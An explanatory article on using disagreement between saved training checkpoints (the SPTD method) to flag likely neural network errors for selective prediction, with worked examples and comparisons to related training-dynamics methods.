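# Disagreement between training checkpoints as a signal of neural network errors

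## Catching a network's errors at prediction time

Checkpoint disagreement helps estimate which of a neural network's predictions are wrong. It compares the finished network's prediction for a new input with the predictions of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Suppose a network sorts photographs by the animal in them and labels two photographs dog. For the first photograph, four checkpoints from late in training predict cat, dog, cat and dog. For the second, all four predict dog. The first photograph's label was still changing shortly before training stopped, and a little more training might have changed it again.

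Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics*, treat this wavering as a sign of possible error. They add up an input's disagreements, giving later ones more weight, and reject the input if the total is too high. They also plotted the most stable and the most unstable test images from several image collections. For the correctly classified images, predictions disagreed with the final label mostly early in training, while predictions for the misclassified ones kept switching class until near the end. These images are extremes chosen to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is.

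### Training and what it leaves behind

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes this function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the search for good values of them. The search needs examples with known labels and a loss function, which measures how badly the current parameters do on an example. The usual procedure is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step it draws a small random batch of examples, a mini-batch, finds the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the parameters a little that way:

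$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \nu \, \nabla_\theta \, \ell(f_{\theta_t}(X_t), y_t)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss, and X and y for the inputs and labels in the mini-batch. The learning rate ν controls the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Because each mini-batch is a different random sample, successive steps change the parameters in somewhat different directions, and the predicted class of an input near the border between two classes can change from one step to the next.

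A checkpoint is a copy of the network's parameters saved during training. An earlier checkpoint is a working classifier that has had less training. Engineers save checkpoints so that they can resume a long job if it crashes or loses its machine. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as established practice, especially on shared clusters. The last checkpoint is the final model, whose predictions people use.

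The paper's image experiments saved a checkpoint every 50 mini-batches of 128 images, far more often than restarting a job requires. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch is about 390 mini-batches. Training for 200 epochs therefore produces about 1,500 checkpoints, each of which can make its own prediction for any image.

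Researchers normally divide their labelled examples into separate training, validation and test sets. SGD uses the training set to fit the network's parameters. Researchers use the validation set, which SGD never uses, to make other decisions, such as how suspicious a prediction must look before the system withholds it. They keep the test set aside until the end (CIFAR-10 reserves 10,000 images for this), then run the method on it without the labels and use the labels afterward to count the errors. This imitates real use as long as the test examples resemble the inputs the network will receive later.

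### Ranking predictions without their labels

In real use the correct label is unknown, so a score for catching errors has to rely on the input, the final model and whatever was saved from training. Such a score can reasonably be expected to rank predictions from least to most suspect.

Selective prediction puts such a ranking to work by letting the model abstain. A selective predictor consists of a classifier f, a score g and a threshold τ:

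$$(f,g)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) \le \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here a high g marks a prediction as suspect, because the score is made of disagreements. Work that starts from a confidence score reverses the inequality. The setting determines what happens after an abstention. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), deferred images went to a separate pathway for review by a radiologist, and the evaluation did not count them as diagnosed by the classifier.

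How often a model should abstain depends on the penalty for abstaining. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes the classical treatment, Chow's rule from 1957, which assigns a penalty of 1 to an error, 0 to a correct answer and a fixed amount c to an abstention. If the prediction is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the model should answer only when p is at least 1 − c. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, p must be at least 90%. The rule requires the true p, but a network provides only an estimate of it.

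At a given threshold τ, coverage is the share of inputs the model answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those inputs. Raising τ increases coverage and usually lets in more errors. The selective risk is the error rate on the answered inputs, and the risk-coverage curve plots it against coverage for every possible threshold.

Ten predictions are enough to see how this works. Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, use an example with six right predictions and four wrong ones, which a fairly good score puts in the following order, least suspicious first:

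| Rank | Prediction | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | right | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | wrong | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | wrong | 60% | 67% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 57% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 63% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 56% |
| 10 | right | 100% | 60% |

With a threshold just after rank 4, the model answers four of the ten inputs and makes no errors. A perfect score would have ranked all six correct predictions first, allowing 60% coverage without an error. Higher coverage would include wrong predictions even with a perfect score, so at 80% coverage the best possible selective accuracy is six out of eight, or 75%.

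The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ranking in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with a tie counting as half. The example has 6 correct predictions and 4 errors, which make 24 pairs. The correct prediction at rank 8 has a more suspicious score than three of the errors, and the one at rank 10 has a more suspicious score than all four, so 7 pairs are in the wrong order and 17 are in the right order. The AUROC is therefore 17/24, or about 0.71. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

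The area under the risk-coverage curve is the other common summary. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, computes it as the average of the selective risk over all ranks, so lower is better. For the ten predictions above, the area is 0.22, compared with 0.40 for a random order and 0.11 for a perfect one.

The two summaries can lead to opposite conclusions, as in a second example from Gu and Hopkins. The classifier gets nine of ten predictions right, and the score ranks its single error third from the top, among the predictions it marks as safest. Only two of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.22, much worse than guessing. Yet the area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.14, which looks better than the 0.22 of the first example. The area is lower only because the classifier is more accurate, and a random order would have given 0.10. Comparing areas between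 networks of different accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare error scores.

AUROC weights all misordered pairs equally, wherever they fall in the ranking, but a user who wants to answer 90% of inputs cares about one region of the accuracy-coverage curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) warns that a higher AUROC does not always mean a better accuracy-coverage curve. AUROC is also a poor guide to false alarms when errors are rare, because even a small fraction of the correct predictions can outnumber the errors.

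### Softmax response and confident errors

Any new score has to beat a very cheap one. The last layer of a classification network produces one number per class, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into positive values that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A network predicts the class with the largest softmax output, and the softmax response is that output, read as confidence. It takes no extra computation. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as the baseline for spotting errors in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) still uses a calibrated version of it as the standard starting point.

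Softmax response is also a strong baseline. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used about 5,000 labelled images to set a threshold on the softmax response of a CIFAR-10 network with about 93.5% accuracy, aiming for an error rate of at most 1%. On a separate set of about the same size, the threshold accepted 78.6% of the images, and the network misclassified 0.92% of those. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, softmax response clearly beat a method that needs more computation because it runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off. Gu and Hopkins found that the repeated runs did better on several language tasks, though softmax response also performed well.

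A softmax response can be close to 1 even when the predicted label is wrong. This is partly because the exponential in the softmax formula turns modest differences between logits into large differences in confidence. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The softmax values must also add up to 1 across the network's classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

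Training adds to this because the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the value the network gives to the true class, never quite reaches zero. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, SGD can still lower the loss by making the same predictions more extreme. They observed this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which is harder than CIFAR-10 and has a hundred classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on test images got worse because the network's probabilities had become less reliable. They also found that larger networks were more overconfident, although they did not claim that size was the cause. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also reports underconfident models, and consistent differences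 between model families.

A network's confidence can be poorly calibrated and still help catch errors. Calibration means that confidence matches frequency, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made at 0.8 are right. Ranking only requires wrong predictions to get lower confidence than right ones, so a network can overstate every confidence and still rank its errors last. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 test, the wrong predictions had an average confidence of 80%, which is terrible calibration for predictions that are all wrong. The AUROC was still 93%, because the right predictions usually scored higher.

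The damage comes from errors that score as high as correct predictions, and rescaling the scores does little to fix this. Temperature scaling, the common remedy for miscalibration, divides all logits by one constant fitted on validation data. With two classes this leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, and with more classes Rabanser and Papernot find that it seldom changes the order enough to help. They conclude that progress requires scores that reorder predictions, for instance by using richer features of the input or by combining several models, as deep ensembles do with separately trained networks. Rabanser has a stake in that conclusion as lead author of the checkpoint method, but the argument about order holds regardless. Saved checkpoints might supply the extra information, because two inputs with the same final softmax response can have very different histories during training.

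### A failing run is a different problem

Training dynamics, the way a network changes during training, can also predict whether a whole training run will fail. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, recorded 23,788 short runs on two image datasets. They counted a run as failed if its loss diverged or its final accuracy was below a fixed threshold, which was 45% for one of the networks on CIFAR-10. They predicted failure from settings such as the learning rate, together with the loss, training accuracy, and gradient and parameter statistics from the first five epochs. The AUROC exceeded 0.99 for all six combinations of network and dataset, on a sample that deliberately included many borderline runs.

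That figure comes from pairs of one failed run and one successful run, so it differs from the similar-sounding target for an error score. Such a forecast gives a single number for the whole network, so it cannot rank the images. The CIFAR-10 network of Rabanser and colleagues reached 92.9% accuracy, a successful run by any such standard, but still mislabelled about 710 of the 10,000 test images.

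## How checkpoint disagreement is turned into a score

To catch errors like those on the 710 images, Rabanser and colleagues turn each image's checkpoint disagreements into a score. They call the method Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics, or SPTD.

### The weighted sum

Number the checkpoints from 1 to T in the order of training, so that f with the subscript t is the classifier saved at checkpoint t, and f with the subscript T is the final model. For a new input x, SPTD compares each checkpoint's label with the final model's label:

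$$a_t(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f_t(x) = f_T(x) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It multiplies each disagreement by a weight that grows over the course of training, then adds up the results:

$$v_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^k, \qquad g(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t \, a_t(x)$$

The exponent k, which can be 0 or any positive number, controls how steeply the weights rise. The system abstains if g(x) is above the threshold τ.

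This calculation does not use the correct label. It compares each checkpoint's label with the final model's, whether or not the final model is right. The score rises by the same amount whether the final model corrected a checkpoint's mistake or replaced its correct label with a wrong one. An input that every checkpoint gives the same wrong label scores 0, the value that indicates the lowest risk of error.

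In an example with ten checkpoints and k = 2, input A's predicted label differs from its final label at checkpoints 1, 2 and 3, and input B's differs at checkpoints 3, 7 and 9.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 |
| A disagrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
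| B disagrees | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The score for A is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14, and the score for B is 0.09 + 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.39. A plain count gives 3 for both. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would answer on A and abstain on B.

These numbers apply only to this example, because the scale of g depends on T and k. The last checkpoint always agrees with itself, so the highest possible score here is 2.85, for an input whose first nine labels all differ from the last. With 1,600 checkpoints and k = 2, the settings Rabanser and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the maximum is about 533. Anyone who changes the number of checkpoints or the exponent therefore has to set the threshold again.

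### What the exponent decides

With k = 0, every weight is 1 and g is the unweighted count of disagreements. With k = 1, the weights rise linearly, so a disagreement halfway through training counts half as much as one at the end. It counts a quarter as much with k = 2 and an eighth as much with k = 3.

The choice of k matters most when comparing an input that has a single late disagreement with one that has several earlier ones. Suppose input C has a different label only at checkpoint 9, and input D at checkpoints 2, 4, 5 and 6. With k = 1, C scores 0.9 and D scores 1.7, so D looks more suspect. With k = 2, both score 0.81. With k = 3, C scores 0.73 and D scores 0.41, so C looks more suspect.

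When k is very large, the score depends almost entirely on the latest disagreement. At k = 50, checkpoint 7 has about four millionths of the weight of checkpoint 9, so earlier disagreements do little except break ties. All the scores become tiny, but this doesn't affect a ranking.

How large k must be for the score to depend effectively only on the last disagreement varies with the number of checkpoints. With 1,600 checkpoints, k = 5 is still far from that point, because checkpoint 1,598 has 99.7% of the weight of checkpoint 1,599. The last tenth of training carries 47% of the total weight at k = 5, compared with 27% at k = 2 and 10% at k = 0.

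Rabanser and colleagues chose rising weights because earlier research had found that networks settle on their predictions for easy training examples sooner than for hard ones. They assumed that the same is true of new inputs. The formula (t/T)^k is one convenient way to make the weights rise.

### Other scores from the same checkpoints

The last-disagreement score keeps only the weight of the latest checkpoint that disagreed:

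$$s_{\text{last}}(x) = \max_{t:\, a_t(x) = 1} v_t$$

An input without any disagreement gets 0. For k = 2, the score is 0.09 for A, whose label settled after checkpoint 3, and 0.81 for B, whose label settled after checkpoint 9. Any positive k gives the same ranking, because later checkpoints always have larger weights. The score measures how long the network took to settle on its answer. It does not depend on what happened before that, so it cannot separate B from C, whose label changed only once, late in training. The weighted sum separates B from C but gives C and D the same score, although D's label had settled by checkpoint 7.

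Both of these scores compare every checkpoint with the final model. The jump score instead compares each checkpoint with the one just before it. With j equal to 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match, it is

$$s_{\text{jump}}(x) = \sum_{t=2}^{T} v_t \, j_t(x)$$

The paper subtracts this sum from 1, which only reverses the scale, so low values are the suspicious ones. If there are two classes, A's label changes once, at checkpoint 4, so its jump score is 0.16. B's label changes at checkpoints 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so its jump score is 3.19.

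With more than two classes, the jump score also rises when the prediction changes from one label to another and neither is the final label. If A's first three labels were cat, fox and wolf before it settled on dog, its jump score would be 0.29 instead of 0.16. The weighted sum would stay at 0.14 because it depends only on whether each label was dog.

However, the jump score doesn't measure how long a different label lasted. Suppose input E is labeled a cat at the first nine checkpoints and a dog at the tenth. No earlier checkpoint matches the final label, so the weighted sum is at its maximum of 2.85. But the label changes only once, so the jump score is 1.00, less than a third of B's score.

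The following table has all five inputs, for two classes and k = 2.

| Input | Checkpoints that disagree | Plain count | Weighted sum | Last disagreement | Jump score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| B | 3, 7, 9 | 3 | 1.39 | 0.81 | 3.19 |
| C | 9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
| D | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| E | 1 to 9 | 9 | 2.85 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

All three weighted scores rank A as the safest input, but they differ on which input is most suspect. It is E under the weighted sum and B under the jump score, while B, C and E tie under the last-disagreement score. Only tests on real errors can show which ranking is most useful.

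A fourth kind of score uses the network's softmax outputs instead of its labels. It follows some number z over the checkpoints and measures how much it varies:

$$s_{\text{var}}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, (z_t - \mu)^2$$

Here μ is the plain average of z over all checkpoints, and the weights w rise during training. Rabanser and colleagues tried three choices for z:

- the confidence, which is the softmax response at that checkpoint
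- the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equal
- the top-two gap, which is the difference between the two largest class probabilities

With two classes, all three depend on the same probability. With more classes, they can rank predictions differently. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same confidence as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The first set is more uncertain by the gap (0 against 0.25), but the second is more uncertain by the entropy (0.69 against 1.04).

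Variance scores can't be computed from the label records of A and B alone, so this example uses made-up confidences. Suppose A's confidence was 0.55 at the first five checkpoints and 0.95 at the last five, while B's was 0.55 throughout, even as its label switched back and forth. With weights of (t/10)², the variance score for confidence is 0.154 for A and 0 for B. The score therefore marks A as the more likely error, although A's confidence changed only by rising for a label the network already predicted. Label switches at constant confidence don't affect this score, but unlike the other scores, it can detect a drop in confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 when the label stays the same.

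Rabanser and colleagues support the variance score with a calculation for a simple two-class linear classifier. They assume that the parameters of the late checkpoints scatter around an average in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If p is the probability that the average classifier gives to the correct class, the variance of the confidence is then at most about

$$2\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

times a factor that depends on the input and on the amount of scatter. Other things equal, this limit is about 640 times lower at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, and the paper concludes that confidently correct predictions should vary little. But the formula is symmetric. The limit is just as low at p = 0.01, where the classifier is confidently wrong. Even in this idealized setting, then, a steady confidence is no guarantee of a correct answer.

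### Which version ranks errors best

Rabanser and colleagues compared the weighted sum with the last-disagreement score on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Food101 (photographs of dishes) and Stanford Cars (photographs of cars). The sum gave the better trade-off between accuracy and coverage on all four, which they attribute to noise in the last-disagreement score. The last disagreement on an input can come at quite different times in two training runs that differ only in their random mini-batches, while a sum over all the disagreements should be steadier. This is plausible, because a single disagreeing checkpoint near the end can move an input from the safest group to the most suspect one. But the comparison tested only which score ranks errors better, not how much the last disagreement varies between runs, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

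They also varied the exponent k and found that values between 1 and 3 worked best, though the results were not very sensitive to it. When k was too large, accuracy fell at medium coverage. Their main experiments used k = 2 for both CIFAR collections, k = 3 for Food101 and k = 5 for Stanford Cars. They don't explain why they used 5, which is outside the range they recommend.

On CIFAR-10, Rabanser and colleagues also tested equal weights and exponents between 0 and 1, which make the weights rise quickly at first and then level off. Convex weights, which rise more and more steeply, did best. This supports giving early disagreements less weight, at least on this dataset. They also conclude that large parts of training contain useful information. The loss of accuracy at high k is consistent with this, since a high k discards most of training.

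Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) tested the second conclusion more directly in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, an earlier version of the same work with a different formula for the score, but their test is less convincing than it looks. They computed the score from only the last part of training and measured the error rate on the accepted images. On CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage, the error rate was 0.64% with all checkpoints, 0.72% with the last half and 0.79% with the last tenth. However, the error rate at 100% coverage also rose, from 6.07% to 6.20%. At full coverage the final model answers on every image, so the choice of earlier checkpoints cannot affect its errors. Something else must have differed between the conditions, and its effect was nearly as large as the one they were looking for.

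In 2022, Rabanser and colleagues used an average instead of a sum: up to a reversal of direction, the score was the mean of (t/T)^k over the checkpoints that disagreed. It worked best with k = 0.05, which shows that a good exponent for one score need not suit another. Extra disagreements early in training lower this average, so they make an input look safer. For example, E has nine disagreements and scores 0.957, so it looks safer than C, which has one and scores 0.995. In the 2025 sum, an additional disagreement can never lower the score.

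Both versions report that convex weights work best, but the curves differ. The 2022 weight, 1 − (t/T)^0.05, represents how safe a disagreement is. It drops steeply at the start of training and is almost flat afterward, so it barely differs between the middle and the end. The 2025 weights stay low early on and rise fastest at the end. The two findings therefore do not independently confirm one rule. The range from 1 to 3 applies only to the sum.

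There is less evidence against the jump and variance scores. In 2022 Rabanser and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house-number photographs and traffic signs, using the best exponent for each score. None of them consistently beat the average score. The 2025 paper states that they do worse than its main method, but it does not plot them against the new sum. An engineer who has already saved the checkpoints could also try the jump score with almost no extra work, since it uses the same labels.

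The 2025 paper directly compares SPTD with one score based on the network's raw outputs, and SPTD ranked errors better. For that score, Rabanser and colleagues adapted a method by Swayamdipta and colleagues, who had used training dynamics to sort training examples by difficulty. The original method follows the network's output for the correct class. Because that class is unknown for a new input, the adapted version takes the variance of the largest logit, whichever class it belongs to.

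They credit SPTD's weighting of the checkpoints for the difference. But SPTD uses both weights and labels while the other score uses neither, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes. Elsewhere they argue for labels on the grounds that confidence and similar quantities are only a noisy proxy for the event of interest, while a changed label is the most direct sign of a possible error. This too is a conjecture. The 2022 test of weighted variance scores comes closer to checking it, since both kinds of score used weights, and the variance scores did not consistently perform better. A clean test would apply the same weights to the labels and to the logits of the same network.

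### Predicting numbers instead of labels

In regression, a network predicts a number, such as the price of a house. Two checkpoints almost never produce exactly the same number, so a yes-or-no disagreement would be 1 nearly everywhere. SPTD uses the distance to the final prediction instead:

$$a_t(x) = \lvert f_t(x) - f_T(x) \rvert$$

The weights, the sum and the threshold rule stay the same. With four checkpoints and k = 2, the weights are 1/16, 1/4, 9/16 and 1. For one house, the predicted prices are 200, 260, 290 and 300 thousand dollars. Their distances to the final prediction are 100, 40, 10 and 0, so the score is 6.25 + 10 + 5.63 ≈ 21.9. For a second house, the predictions are 300, 310, 260 and 300, and the score is 2.5 + 22.5 = 25. The second house's distances add up to only a third of the first's, but its prediction is more suspect because it changed by 40 thousand dollars just before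 the end.

Here the score depends on the units. If one house costs ten times as much as another and its predicted price swings by the same percentages across checkpoints, its score is ten times as high. That suits a user who cares about errors in dollars, but a user who cares about percentage errors would reject too many predictions for expensive houses.

The final prediction might also be a poor reference if training stopped at an unusual moment. Rabanser and colleagues therefore tried replacing it with the average prediction of the last few checkpoints. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those with the final model alone, however many checkpoints they averaged.

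The regression score was tested on house prices in California (20,640 examples), the strength of concrete (1,030) and the toxicity of chemicals to fish (546). The networks were very small, and each training step used all the training examples instead of a random mini-batch, so differences between mini-batches could not cause the disagreements. The checkpoints differed from the final model because the parameters were still moving toward their final values. The score was still about as useful as a deep ensemble, so random mini-batches do not seem necessary.

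Accuracy in the sense of right and wrong labels does not apply to such predictions. Rabanser and colleagues measured R² on the accepted inputs instead:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared errors, and the denominator measures how widely the true values y spread around their average. A perfect predictor has an R² of 1. Abstaining changes both the numerator and the denominator. If the system rejects the most expensive houses, the remaining prices are closer together, and R² can fall even though the average error is smaller.

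A forecast of a time series consists of several numbers, for example the demand for a product on each of the next seven days. SPTD calculates the regression score for every future time point and adds them up over the forecast horizon, which contains R points:

$$g(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t \, \lvert f_t(x)_r - f_T(x)_r \rvert$$

The system then accepts or rejects the forecast as a whole. A checkpoint that differs from the final forecast by 5 units on each of six days adds as much to the total as one that differs by 30 units on a single day, so the total does not show whether the whole forecast was unstable or only one day of it. The separate daily sums would show this.

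Longer horizons and larger values also raise the score. Rabanser and colleagues tested it mainly on data from the M4 forecasting competition, with a measure that rewards narrow prediction ranges and penalizes true values that fall outside them. This measure divides by the typical change from one season to the next, so that large and small series are comparable. The formula for g has no such division, so if one threshold is used for many series, a series with large values may look unstable just because of its scale. Dividing the distances by the same seasonal change would be a natural correction.

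The same method works for any task where we can measure how far apart two predictions are. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using it for finding objects in images and outlining them, but they tested neither.

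## Forgetting counts, snapshots and ensembles

SPTD's rising weights come from research on training examples, where researchers know the correct label and can see when a network predicts it. Other researchers had already run checkpoints on new inputs, mainly to make predictions more accurate. Another group of methods compares networks from separate training runs. All of these methods collect several predictions for the same input, but they differ in whether they need the correct label, whether they work on inputs outside the training set, and how many networks they require training.

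### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network loses a training example that it had already learned. A forgetting event happens when the network classifies the example correctly at one step of SGD and wrongly at the next. If acc is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the condition is

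$$\text{acc}_t(x) > \text{acc}_{t+1}(x)$$

Running the network on every example after every step would take far too long, so Toneva and colleagues checked each example only when it came up in a mini-batch, once per epoch. Their forgetting counts are therefore lower bounds.

A forgetting event differs from a checkpoint disagreement. Suppose five checkpoints label a photograph cat, dog, cat, dog and dog. Checkpoints 1 and 3 disagree with the final label, whatever the animal is. The number of forgetting events depends on the animal. If it is a dog, there is one, between checkpoints 2 and 3. If it is a cat, there are two, and the final model is wrong. If it is a fox, there are none, because the network never had the right label to lose. (When they rank examples, Toneva and colleagues treat one that the network never learns as forgotten infinitely often.)

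They trained networks five times on each of three image collections and looked for training examples that the network learned and never forgot in any of the five runs. These made up 91.7% of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 75.3% of the same digits after one fixed shuffling of the pixels. On CIFAR-10 they made up only 31.3%, although the network's test error was just 4%. For most CIFAR-10 training images, the network forgot the correct label or never learned it in at least one of the five runs, so a change of label is far too common to mark an error by itself.

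The counts do depend on the examples, though. Counts from two different runs had an average correlation of 89%. To see how much forgetting happens by chance, Toneva and colleagues also replaced the real SGD steps with shuffled ones, and no example was then forgotten more than twice. In normal training, the images with the highest counts tended to be unusual, such as a truck against a brown background. When the researchers changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the most forgotten examples were ones with changed labels, and every example with a changed label was forgotten at least once.

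The later the network first classified an example correctly, the more forgetting events that example tended to have, but the rank correlation was only 0.56. The network got many images right within the first three or four epochs and later forgot them. It can therefore get an example right early without settling on that prediction early, and SPTD is closer to measuring when it settles.

Forgetting counts can also help select training images to remove. Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 training images with the fewest forgetting events and trained a new network on the rest. It was about as accurate as a network trained on all the images, while removing images at random lowered accuracy quickly.

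### Dataset cartography

A forgetting count treats a narrow mistake and a confident one alike. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used the network's probabilities instead. They trained a language model, RoBERTa-large, on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and saved the probability of the correct label y* at the end of each of E epochs. For every training example they calculated the mean and the standard deviation:

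$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y^* \mid x), \qquad \hat{\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e(y^* \mid x) - \hat{\mu}\right)^2}$$

"Dataset Cartography" defines an example's confidence as the mean probability the model assigns to its true label across training epochs, and its variability as the standard deviation of that probability. Plotting one against the other gives a map of the dataset with three regions. Easy-to-learn examples have high confidence and low variability, hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, and ambiguous examples have high variability.

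Without the correct labels, this map can fail to separate easy examples from hard ones. In a two-class problem, suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.95 at every epoch for an easy example and 0.05 at every epoch for a hard one, which the network therefore gets wrong every time. Both have a variability of 0, so only the mean separates them. For a third, ambiguous example, the probability alternates between 0.95 and 0.05, which gives a mean of 0.5 and a variability of 0.45. Someone who doesn't know the correct labels sees a highest class probability of 0.95 at every epoch for all three examples. They can still identify the ambiguous example because its predicted label switches, but they can't tell the easy example from the hard one.

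In a training set, such steady mistakes often point to a wrong label. Swayamdipta and colleagues deliberately flipped some labels and used the results to fit a simple detector whose only input was the mean probability. It flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 sentence pairs in SNLI, a standard collection for this task. Two of the researchers then relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

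The ambiguous examples were the most useful for training. On WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, a model trained on the most ambiguous third of the data got 78.7% right, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for all the data. On a separately built test, it got 87.6%, compared with 86.0% for the model trained on all the data. A model trained on a third chosen by forgetting events got 75.5% on WinoGrande and 84.8% on the other test.

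Forgetting counts and data maps each use a single training run, but neither can score a new input because both need the correct label. Substituting the final model's label would treat every final prediction as right, when the purpose of an error score is to estimate whether it is. SPTD uses the final label as its reference, but only to measure how long the network took to settle on it.

### Prediction depth and settling time

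In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) looked in two places for the point at which a network's answer is settled. The first is the series of layers through which the finished network processes an image. After each layer, they added a simple classifier that finds the 30 training images with the most similar internal values and takes a vote among their labels. The prediction depth of an input is the earliest layer from which this vote and all later ones match the network's final label.

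Rabanser and colleagues describe prediction depth as the first layer at which such a classifier is correct. Baldock and colleagues considered that definition but compared the classifier with the network's own prediction instead. Their version therefore needs no correct label for the input and works on new images. It requires one trained network and access to its training data.

Baldock and colleagues define the iteration learned as the training step from which the network's label for an input always equals its final label. The last-disagreement score is based on the same quantity, apart from the spacing of the checkpoints. Baldock and colleagues published their definition four years before SPTD's final version, and it also covers inputs outside the training set.

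To connect the two, they trained 250 networks on each dataset, each time holding out a different random tenth of the training images for validation. Held-out images with a small prediction depth tended to settle early in training, and the network was right about them more often. The result held for four image datasets and three kinds of network. Rabanser and colleagues present the step from training examples to test inputs as the novelty of their method, so this earlier evidence deserves some credit, though it is indirect. Baldock and colleagues linked settling time to depth and depth to accuracy, and two such correlations don't guarantee that settling time itself predicts errors well.

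They also found inputs for which the network settles on the wrong answer in its early layers. Networks trained on different random parts of the data usually agreed on images with a small depth, whether or not the shared answer was correct. Among the CIFAR-10 birds, the clearest cases were birds in flight against a blue background, which look like airplanes. The network nearly always mislabeled these images, and its prediction stayed the same from an early layer onward.

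Late learning can also make predictions worse. Baldock and colleagues assigned random labels to 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Early in training, the network put many of these images in their original classes, and it learned the random labels only later. For the 100 held-out images that best fitted a pattern they call ambiguous without the label, a vote after the fourth layer was right 98% of the time, while the full network was right only 25% of the time. But they found these images by checking how the network handled them when it had trained on their correct labels. This can't be done for a new input, so the improvement isn't available in practice.

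### Variance of gradients

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, used checkpoints in a way closer to SPTD. At each checkpoint they calculated the gradient of one class's logit with respect to the image, which is how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower that logit. They measured how much each pixel's gradient varied between checkpoints, averaged this over the pixels, and compared the result with that of other images in the same class. A high score means that different parts of the image matter to the prediction at different checkpoints.

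The score can be computed for either the correct class or the predicted one, so it also works on new inputs without labels. Agarwal and colleagues found that test images with higher scores had higher error rates on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When they used predicted labels instead of correct ones, the error rate was still higher in the top tenth of test images than in the bottom tenth. Three checkpoints from the end of training were enough for a stable ranking.

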